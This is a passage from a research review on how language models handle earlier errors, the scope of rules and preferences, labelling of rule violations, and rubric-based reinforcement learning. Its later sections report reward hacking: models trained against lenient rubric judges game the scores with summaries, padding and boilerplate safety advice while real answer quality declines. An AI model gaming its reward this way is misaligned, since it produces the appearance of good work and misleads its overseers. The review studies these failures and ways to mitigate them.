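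Research on larger models has measured accuracy instead of corrective gain. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, sometimes with an incorrect solution in view, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. Averaged over four mathematics competitions, the results for five of the models were:

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution in view |
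|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The strongest models lost only two or three points, while the smaller ones lost far more. The open models still lost points on most of the tests when they were told that the solution was wrong and warned not to copy it. In an arithmetic puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of answers, the new attempts still resembled the rejected one.

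Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a solution wrong. On one competition, this raised its accuracy when shown a wrong solution from 17.5% to 40.6%. The untrained model scored 51.9% when shown no solution. The trained model also made less use of correct solutions.

Reasoning before answering may do more than model size to keep earlier errors from causing new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted errors into the record of their earlier answers. When models answered immediately, more errors in the record led to more new errors, even in models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned first were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to those answers, whereas Cheng and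 colleagues' models had to read the wrong solution to check it.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found much larger losses in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the conversation already contained wrong answers attributed to the model, accuracy on spatial problems fell by an average of 37%. Nobody had pointed out the mistakes, so the result concerns uncorrected errors and not feedback. Models also copied correct answers. After seeing one valid program five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same solution in all 50 attempts on three of five problems.

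### Instructions that spread

If a user tells an assistant, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," the assistant may also stop using them in messages to the user's friends. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) call this overgeneralization in *RLVF*, and tested for it with 100 rules, each meant for only some situations. One rule asked for code without explanations in answer to specific Python questions. It should affect "How can I implement backprop in Python?" but not a question about whether Python is more popular than another language, let alone one about the Haitian revolution.

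Their method, C3PO, turns a rule into training data:

1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the rule applies, and "near-scope" requests that look similar but fall outside it. Unrelated requests come from an existing collection.
2. The model answers all of them without the rule, then revises its answers to the first group to follow it.
3. Training makes the revisions more likely than the original answers in the first group, and keeps the original answers likely in the other two.

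The training loss has one part for each group:

L = L_DPO(rule applies) + λ₁ · L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope)

DPO, or direct preference optimization, widens the gap in probability between a preferred answer and a rejected one. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, here trains the model on its own original answers. The two λs set how strongly training protects existing behaviour.

The researchers compared C3PO with other methods on a seven-billion-parameter model. In the table, the first score is the improvement in following the rule where it applies, with 1 the best possible. The second is the average size of the change elsewhere, which should be 0. The last column is the average of the first score and one minus the second.

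| Method | Follows the rule where it applies | Changes other answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Rule in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on the revisions | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

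The rule spread to requests where it didn't apply, even though the prompt told the model to use it only where relevant. The other methods that limited this spread also made the model follow the rule less where it did apply. C3PO limited the spread equally well with a smaller loss of compliance. A stricter version of C3PO, which tried to preserve all of the model's token probabilities on other requests, made the model worse at following the rule.

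C3PO relies on GPT-4 to decide where a rule stops applying, and GPT-4 also judged most of the results. If the user also wanted emails to clients to be formal, but GPT-4 treated them as near-scope, training would teach the model to keep the emojis in those emails, and the mistake would not show up in the scores.

### Preferences that apply only sometimes

Much newer models have a related problem with preferences they have stored about a user. For *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) had GPT-5.5 write pairs of situations with the same preference and request, where the preference should affect only one of the answers. They kept the 1,227 pairs that passed their checks. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one version the user can afford it, and in the other has only enough credit for coffee from a self-service urn.

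Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and answered both appropriately in only 4% to 18%. They did much better when choosing from four written replies, with seven of the eight succeeding on 54% to 66% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the list, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and find another shop. A stricter prompt that distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it was relevant reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of applying it in both situations from 71% to 54%.

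These figures may exaggerate the problem. Someone who drinks only one kind of coffee might well prefer another shop to the urn. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that offered one suggestion for each possibility, which can be a sensible way to handle doubt. Still, the stored preferences only describe what a user likes, so descriptions of value can be applied too widely, just as instructions can.

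Models also apply rules too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models were worse at extending a stated preference to new cases that share its reason than at following the original preference. Reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped, and some models then did as well on the new cases as they had on the original preference without a reminder. A summarizing model makes this mistake if it reports dropouts in trials but ignores the 92% of people who never answered a poll.

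Even stating the context may not be enough. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) found that added context generally helped models judge which of two answers a person would prefer, but that the models sometimes ignored it completely.

### What the words leave open

A report that a call failed does not show whether the fault lay in the tool, the argument or the value, or whether the same call would fail again. If the cause was a brief network fault, repeating the call would be right. Similarly, the emoji rule does not specify whether it covers a text message to the boss or an email to the boss's assistant. In both cases the learner must infer how widely the words apply, as listeners in the mushroom game did partly from the form of the sentence. The learner must also infer how long a rule applies, which is why people can keep following one after it has stopped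 being useful.

For small models that repeat failed calls, though, the problem starts before any reasoning about scope, because they copy the call even after a neutral reply. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models treat their earlier outputs as examples of what should come next, much as they learn from examples a user provides. To benefit from a record of failure, a model must first treat the failed call as something to avoid rather than an example to continue.

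## Labels that state facts and labels that state violations

Even when a rule's scope is clear, someone has to decide whether a particular case breaks it. Developers train models to make such decisions, for example about which comments a website should remove, using examples that people have labelled. If a building bans aggressive dogs, a developer can ask labellers directly whether a dog breaks the rule. Or the developer can ask only whether the dog looks aggressive, and automatically count it as a violation if they say yes.

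Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two routes give different answers. People were more likely to report a banned feature than to say that the item broke the rule against it. The second route looks like a sensible shortcut because factual labels are often already available and seem more objective than verdicts, but it relies on a violation being nothing more than the presence of a banned feature.

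### Four rules and two questions

The researchers wrote four rules, each of which bans three features:

| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it has any of these features |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
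| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments for each setting. Twenty people answered the three factual questions about each item without seeing the rule. Twenty others read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Nobody could label for both groups in the same setting. The researchers applied the formula to the answers of each person in the first group, so a single yes counted as a violation.

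Suppose the item is a photo of a big, shaggy dog asleep on a sofa. With invented answers, the two routes might go like this:

| | People asked only for facts | People asked about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 9 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Not well groomed | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Looks aggressive | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Violation | 12 of 20 (at least one yes) | 9 of 20 (direct answer) |

By majority vote, the dog breaks the rule under the formula but not when people judge the violation directly. The formula also counts a yes to any feature, and twelve people said yes to at least one, though no single feature convinced more than nine. If each of three features had an independent 20% chance of a yes, 49% of people would say yes at least once. At 15% per feature, 39% would, so a five-point difference per feature becomes a ten-point difference in the verdict.

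In the actual study, the factual labels implied more violations than the violation labels stated in all four settings. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. It varied widely between items. The two groups differed reliably on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose factual labels were most disputed. The gap would probably be smaller in a random collection of photos, because the researchers chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present.

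People who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. This is weaker evidence that they saw the items differently, because someone who has just said that a meal is allowed can hardly then mark a reason for banning it. But when the researchers asked about the features first, the verdicts did not change significantly.

### Harsher models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each kind of label. They tested the models on new items, using the verdicts of people who knew the rule as the correct answers. In all four settings, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For comments, using a larger model with factual labels raised accuracy by 2.1%, while training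 the original model on labels that stated violations raised it by 5.5%. But the comment results varied a lot between runs, and some differences in them were not statistically significant.

This test favours direct verdicts by design, because it treats them as correct. A school that wants to ban every meal with a lot of fried food might prefer the stricter model. The experiment shows that models trained on facts don't reproduce people's verdicts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to automate those verdicts, but it can't show that the people were right to be lenient.

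### Why people let things pass

The researchers' main hypothesis is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is a harmless mistake, but saying that it breaks the rule could force its owner to move. Suppose that F is the cost of a false accusation, M is the cost of missing a real violation, and p is the labeller's confidence that the banned feature is present. It makes sense to report a violation only if:

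p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the labeller needs to be more than 50% sure before reporting a violation. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the labeller needs to be more than 67% sure. A person who is 60% sure that the dog is large would then say yes to the factual question and no to the question about the rule, while believing the same thing about the dog. The study did not test this explanation directly.

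It tested whether the factual labels differ from direct verdicts only because people who know the rule have more context. For example, "large" may mean one thing for a dog in general and another for a dog in an apartment. Another group answered the factual questions after learning their purpose, such as identifying dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". Their labels still differed significantly from the direct verdicts in every setting. The added context made no significant difference for meals and dogs, and for comments it increased the share of items with a reliable gap from about 4% to 10%.

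People may also weigh severity. Two chips beside a large salad are fried food, but few people would call the plate a violation, and a yes-or-no question about fried food gives them no way to say so. The words "significant amount" in the school rule allow for this case, but most of the features have no such qualification. Balagopalan and colleagues did not vary severity separately. They did rule out question wording as a simpler explanation, since results were much the same whether they asked if an item complied with the rule or broke it.

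### Would a better list of facts close the gap?

More precise questions would probably narrow the gap between the two groups' answers. "Is the dog large?" leaves much more room for leniency than "Does the dog weigh more than 25 kilograms?", and the gap was generally widest on disputed items. But vagueness alone can't explain why the answers differ in one direction, because both groups faced the same vague words. The researchers call for experiments that vary how subjective the features are.

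However, precision creates a different mismatch. A calm 26-kilogram greyhound would break the rule, while a terrier that barks all night would not. To match people's verdicts, the list would need more facts about noise, temperament and guide dogs, and someone would have to think of every exception in advance. The developer could instead ask "Is the dog too large for an apartment?", but that is again a question about the verdict.

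Another option is to keep the factual labels and require more yes votes before counting a violation. This could correct the average harshness, but it would not identify which of two dogs with the same share of yes votes people would let stay.

### Whose standard the labels express

The distinction that Röttger and colleagues draw between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines is a different one, about whether labellers apply their own standard or a shared one. To show the contrast, the researchers divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

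| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is 0 if labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It is low in the top row because one label was much more common than the other, so labellers would agree about 67% of the time by chance alone. The bottom row shows that asking about "criteria" was not enough. Without detailed guidelines, people apparently fell back on their own views.

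Asking labellers for their own views works for a survey of what different people find hateful, while a shared standard is better for a company that has to enforce one policy. Such policies can be very long. In 2021, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators. Under a shared standard, a disagreement suggests that a labeller made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. When people give their own views, a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and it's impossible to tell which from the labels alone. High agreement shows only that people applied the same standard, not that the standard is good.

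Balagopalan and colleagues argue that both of these approaches collect factual labels, because labellers judge whether a post is hateful, not whether it breaks a platform's policy. The difference seems less clear than that, since "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" is close to asking about a violation. Still, the two distinctions are separate, because a developer can ask for facts or for violations and in either case can leave the standard to the labeller or spell it out.

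### Recording which guideline applied

A label such as "sexist" doesn't record why the labeller chose it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes that labellers choose the guidelines that fit a text, without knowing which final label each guideline leads to. The researchers then add the final labels by formula. If the task definition changes, they can apply a new formula without paying people to relabel everything.

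In one test, four people labelled 200 sentences from news articles, using 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair chose "subjective" or "objective" directly and took about 60 minutes per hundred sentences. The other pair chose which guidelines applied and took about 150 minutes per hundred. The second pair disagreed about the guidelines in 115 cases, but in 66 of these their choices led to the same final label, so ordinary labelling would have counted them as agreement.

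Models can also reach the right label for the wrong reason. Ruggeri and colleagues trained one to match social media comments with guidelines on sexism. In its best run, it correctly flagged 788 sexist comments, but for 423 of them it picked the wrong guideline.

Because it hides the final labels, this method is another version of the factual shortcut that uses guidelines instead of features. If people are more lenient when they know their answer will condemn someone, the method won't capture that leniency. The experiment with news sentences could not reveal this problem, because calling a sentence subjective doesn't accuse anyone.

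### What is likely and what should happen

Users can similarly ask a language model to predict a decision or to make one. For *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications or circumstances who differ in race, gender, class or age. In one, two defendants, one White and one Black, have pleaded guilty to loitering. The researchers asked six models what sentence each defendant was likely to get and, separately, what sentence each should get.

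They call a model's ability to keep these questions apart normative-descriptive calibration. They measure it by separation, which is the share of decisions that treat both people equally minus the share of predictions that do. In the criminal justice scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the defendants equally in 100% of its decisions and 5% of its predictions, so its separation was 0.95. GPT-5.5 treated them equally in 100% of both, so its separation was 0.

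In hiring, housing and a few education scenarios, the request for a decision also told the model to select one candidate, which discouraged equal treatment. The table shows each model's average over six domains with and without that instruction:

| Model | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.43 | 0.67 |
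| Mistral Large 3 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | 0.02 |

The measure doesn't check whether the predictions are accurate, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault. In the loitering case, the probation department had recommended the same sentence for both defendants, so equal sentences would be a reasonable prediction. The scores also depend on wording. In a shorter version of the prompts, removing the word "likely" reduced GPT-OSS-120B's separation from 0.51 to 0.06. When choosing between identical candidates, all six models tended to favour whoever came first in the prompt.

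Training on human approval may be one reason models mix up the two questions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models before and after such training. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the model from before the training predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In games with a single round, the model from after it did better in 57 of 71. The researchers conclude that the training shifts predictions from what people do towards what people endorse, which works when the two coincide but not when players bluff or retaliate. Their idea of a norm is fairly broad. It covers both fair, cooperative behaviour and the choices that game theory recommends, which can be selfish.

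An earlier paper, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024), reported a similar shift in models' answers, from what is statistically likely towards an ideal.

### Rules judged together and one at a time

Models that act as judges also give different verdicts when a developer has them check rules one by one instead of all at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 500 conversations both ways, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. When the judges checked rules one by one, any single violation counted as a violation of the whole set. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule on regulated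 advice, but none when it saw the full set.

The two procedures disagreed on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Chance explains some of this increase. If a judge randomly raised a false alarm on 1% of single-rule checks, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. But judges also changed their verdicts on individual rules when they saw the full set. Verdicts shifted significantly on 65–79% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency.

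Combining separate answers by formula gives a harsher result than asking for one overall verdict. This has the same practical consequence as the gap between facts and verdicts that Balagopalan and colleagues found in people, but it is a different gap, because both procedures ask about violations. A developer also cannot assume that a model's overall verdict will match a person's, since *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models were more punitive than people about enforcing social norms.

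### From a comment to a penalty

A training program uses the same shortcut when it converts a description into a lower score, as can happen when developers score answers against a list of criteria. Suppose 80 of 400 people dropped out of one trial, and only one of 400 dropped out of another. "The summary leaves out the dropout rate" may be true of the summaries of both trials, but a doctor would object to the first omission and probably let the second pass. A formula that deducts a point for each such comment can't recover the doctor's standard, because a true description doesn't include the judgement people would make from it. To teach a model that standard, the developer also has to ask the doctor whether each omission matters.

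## Rubrics as a training signal

A doctor can judge whether an omission in an answer matters, but doctors can't review every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers instead write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually weighted by importance. Another model, called the judge, checks each answer against the rubric.

### From a list to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the judge's verdicts into a reward with a weighted sum:

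reward = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose that someone with back pain writes, "I took 1 gram of paracetamol two hours ago and it still hurts. When can I take more?" A model gives two answers:

- **A:** "In two hours. Leave at least four hours between doses, take no more than 1 gram at a time or 4 grams in 24 hours, and check that your other medicines don't contain paracetamol."
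- **B:** "Paracetamol has a recommended dosage, a minimum gap between doses and a daily maximum. Some other medicines contain it too. See a doctor if the pain continues."

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions dosage | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the gap between doses | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the daily maximum | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions other medicines that contain paracetamol | 2 | Yes | Yes |
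| Mentions seeing a doctor | 1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Answer B contains every listed item but doesn't tell the patient when to take the next dose. Training on these scores would favour B over A.

All five criteria check whether the answer includes a specific item. A criterion can also describe a quality that makes an answer valuable, such as "A patient could act on this safely". Adding this criterion with a weight of 6 would raise A's reward slightly, to 0.94, and lower B's to 0.67. It is harder to apply, because a judge needs some medical knowledge to tell whether advice is safe, while almost any judge can tell whether an answer mentions dosage.

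Negative criteria name something an answer should not do. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give an answer that avoids the fault points equal to the size of the criterion's weight. Suppose we add "Tells the patient to take more within four hours of the last dose" to the rubric, with a weight of −6. Both answers avoid this, so A gets 23/24 and B gets 18/24, and A still leads by 5 points. If B also said "You can take another gram now", its reward would fall to 12/24.

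Real rubrics are often more specific than this one. Gunjal and colleagues give one for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. An answer earns 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the problem at first. Answer B's trick would not work here, but the rubric's writer has to know the correct dose. The only negative criterion deducts a point for not mentioning the risk of correcting too fast, so it also requires the answer to include something.

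### What the model sees

In ordinary rubric training, only the judge reads the criteria. The model reads the question, writes an answer and receives a score. It has to discover by trial and error that, for example, mentioning a doctor earns a point, and it never learns from the rubric why that criterion is there.

The criteria are much more useful to a model when they are in its prompt. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical criteria in a model's prompt, its answers scored 0.75 before any rubric training, compared with 0.25 without them. Training with a weak judge never raised the score above 0.38 when the criteria were left out of the prompt. In science, the scores were 0.65 with the criteria and 0.30 without them, and training reached 0.36. The high scores show that the model could already do most of what the rubric required and mainly lacked information about what was wanted. They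 don't prove that the answers were better, since the answers were graded on the same criteria that were in the prompt.

Self-distillation with the criteria or a written comment in context can train a model to use that information without being shown it. In Ye and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar tasks, advice used this way worked better than scores from the same criteria.

### What rubric training achieves

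Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Rubrics extend it to tasks without a single correct answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that rubrics are useful in mathematics too, because a reward based only on the final answer does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This beat training on scores the judge gave without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPQA-Diamond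 uses no rubric, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy a judge. But the researchers had chosen training questions to match the test's subjects, so the result shows transfer to a new format, not to a new field.

A smaller experiment shows where the gain comes from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
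| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over the unaided judge comes from showing the judge a reference answer, and the rubric adds about four points. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. In another comparison, the model scored 37.2% with or without negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make.

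*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to everyday requests. A large model looked at answers of varying quality to 130,000 requests and wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail. A judge used the questions to score two answers to each request from the smaller model being trained. Programs helped check exact requirements, such as how often a letter must appear. The researchers then trained the smaller model with DPO, so it learned from fixed pairs of answers and not from new attempts.

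They compared this with two reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer) and with the same judge working without a checklist:

| Test | Before training | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model | Judge alone | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
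| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two cover general requests. Only the checklists improved all five scores, although the Skywork model did better on both general tests. Checklists performed poorly on safety, picking the preferred answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

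Early in this project, some models began gaming the checklists by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, much as answer B does. In response, the researchers added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and suit its context.

### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways a model can raise its reward without giving better answers. The judge may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or the judge may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric itself is incomplete.

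To measure the judge's errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and counted how many of these credits all three panel models rejected:

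| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit the model earned from the weak judge was undeserved. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained with the stronger judge ended at 0.316. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way. The panel can make mistakes, but it agreed reasonably well with medical and science experts in a separate check.

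The judges' mistaken credits fell into three groups. In 36%, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as one of two conditions. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In 29%, it credited an answer that addressed the right topic but didn't make the required claim. Unlike the people who labelled facts about dogs and school meals, these judges mostly erred by being too lenient.

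Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested this leniency. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gives it credit.

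Developers can't always afford a panel of strong judges, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the model itself. They had it write answers with the rubric in its prompt, and measured how much less probable it found those answers without the rubric:

gap = average of log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question, rubric), per token

The gap is usually negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write as if it had read the rubric. Self-distillation reduces a similar quantity, but here the gap serves only as a measurement. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

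### When the rubric is incomplete

A better judge does not help if the rubric leaves out what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after medical training with the stronger judge. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

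| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had become nearly three times as long. The researchers then sorted 12,956 criteria by what they asked the judge to check, and measured how often the answers met each kind:

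| Kind of criterion | Example | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific claim | States how blood plasma changes in pregnancy | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| List of items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style | Uses language a layperson can understand | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety advice | Tells the user to consult a professional | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
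| Topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Constraint | Does not invent eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness | Contains no medical errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Scores improved most on criteria the model could meet by adding a sentence, such as advice to see a professional. Scores for style and correctness, the criteria that come closest to describing a quality, hardly improved. The model did roughly what Torrance feared students would do when they aim at the criteria.

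The panel's verdict is open to a reasonable objection. The instructions for judging without the rubric told the models to count false claims and mark down long lists with several errors, which is itself a rubric unfavourable to the trained model. Still, a separate count found more incorrect claims in the longer answers. The trained model was making many more claims, but it was not necessarily less accurate per claim, since the proportion that were wrong showed almost no link with meeting criteria that demand content.

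HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and constraints. When the researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench's questions, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The questions differ too, so the balance of the rubrics may not be the only cause of the smaller drop.

### Rise, fall and dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline during training. They trained Qwen3 models on one collection of medical or science questions and tested them every 20 steps on another. Both GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each test answer.

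Both scores rose at first. For the eight-billion-parameter model in medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Strictness alone can't explain this divergence, because a stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout.

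Yang and colleagues blame the fixed rubric. If "well-organized" earns points at every step, a model can open every answer with a bulleted summary and collect them whatever the question. Their remedy removes a random part of the rubric at each step. All the attempts at a question face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and the full rubric returns for testing. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model:

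| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Across model sizes, the best late gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Removing 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than removing none. Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In science, the largest model still lost 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have helped much more, since even the model without dropout scored ten points higher at its peak than the dropout models did later. But recognizing the peak requires occasional checks by a better judge or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found.

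Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward tidy formatting and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raised late scores further in both fields and at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which the attempts differed most lowered late scores, and the late medical score was 27.0%, below the score from ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suspect that the extra weight focused training on the criteria the model was already learning to game.

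### Repairing the rubric

Dropout leaves every criterion unchanged, including the bad ones. Fan and Yoon's method changes the rubric while the model trains. After each stage, a model uses recent answers to rewrite unclear criteria, and the program gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the answers keep failing. The judge also checks separately whether the answer contains the required content and whether anything supports that content, and the lowest of its scores counts.

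The method beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric in every comparison. On PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, it scored between 6.0 and 20.4 points higher. But the best of the other training algorithms with fixed rubrics came within two points of the new method on that test for all three models. For the four-billion-parameter model on HealthBench's hardest conversations, one of these algorithms scored 13.28, above the new method's 13.02.

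Training a fresh model with only the final, repaired rubric gave a score of 9.04 on those conversations. The model had scored 8.83 before training and 10.56 after ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. A rubric rewritten to catch one model's latest mistakes evidently doesn't work as well when used from the start of training. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

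*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs rubrics before training. One model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch it. For example, if the rubric for a question about France's capital covers only the city's name, an answer that places Paris in Asia can still get full marks. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from improving the criteria rather than adding more.

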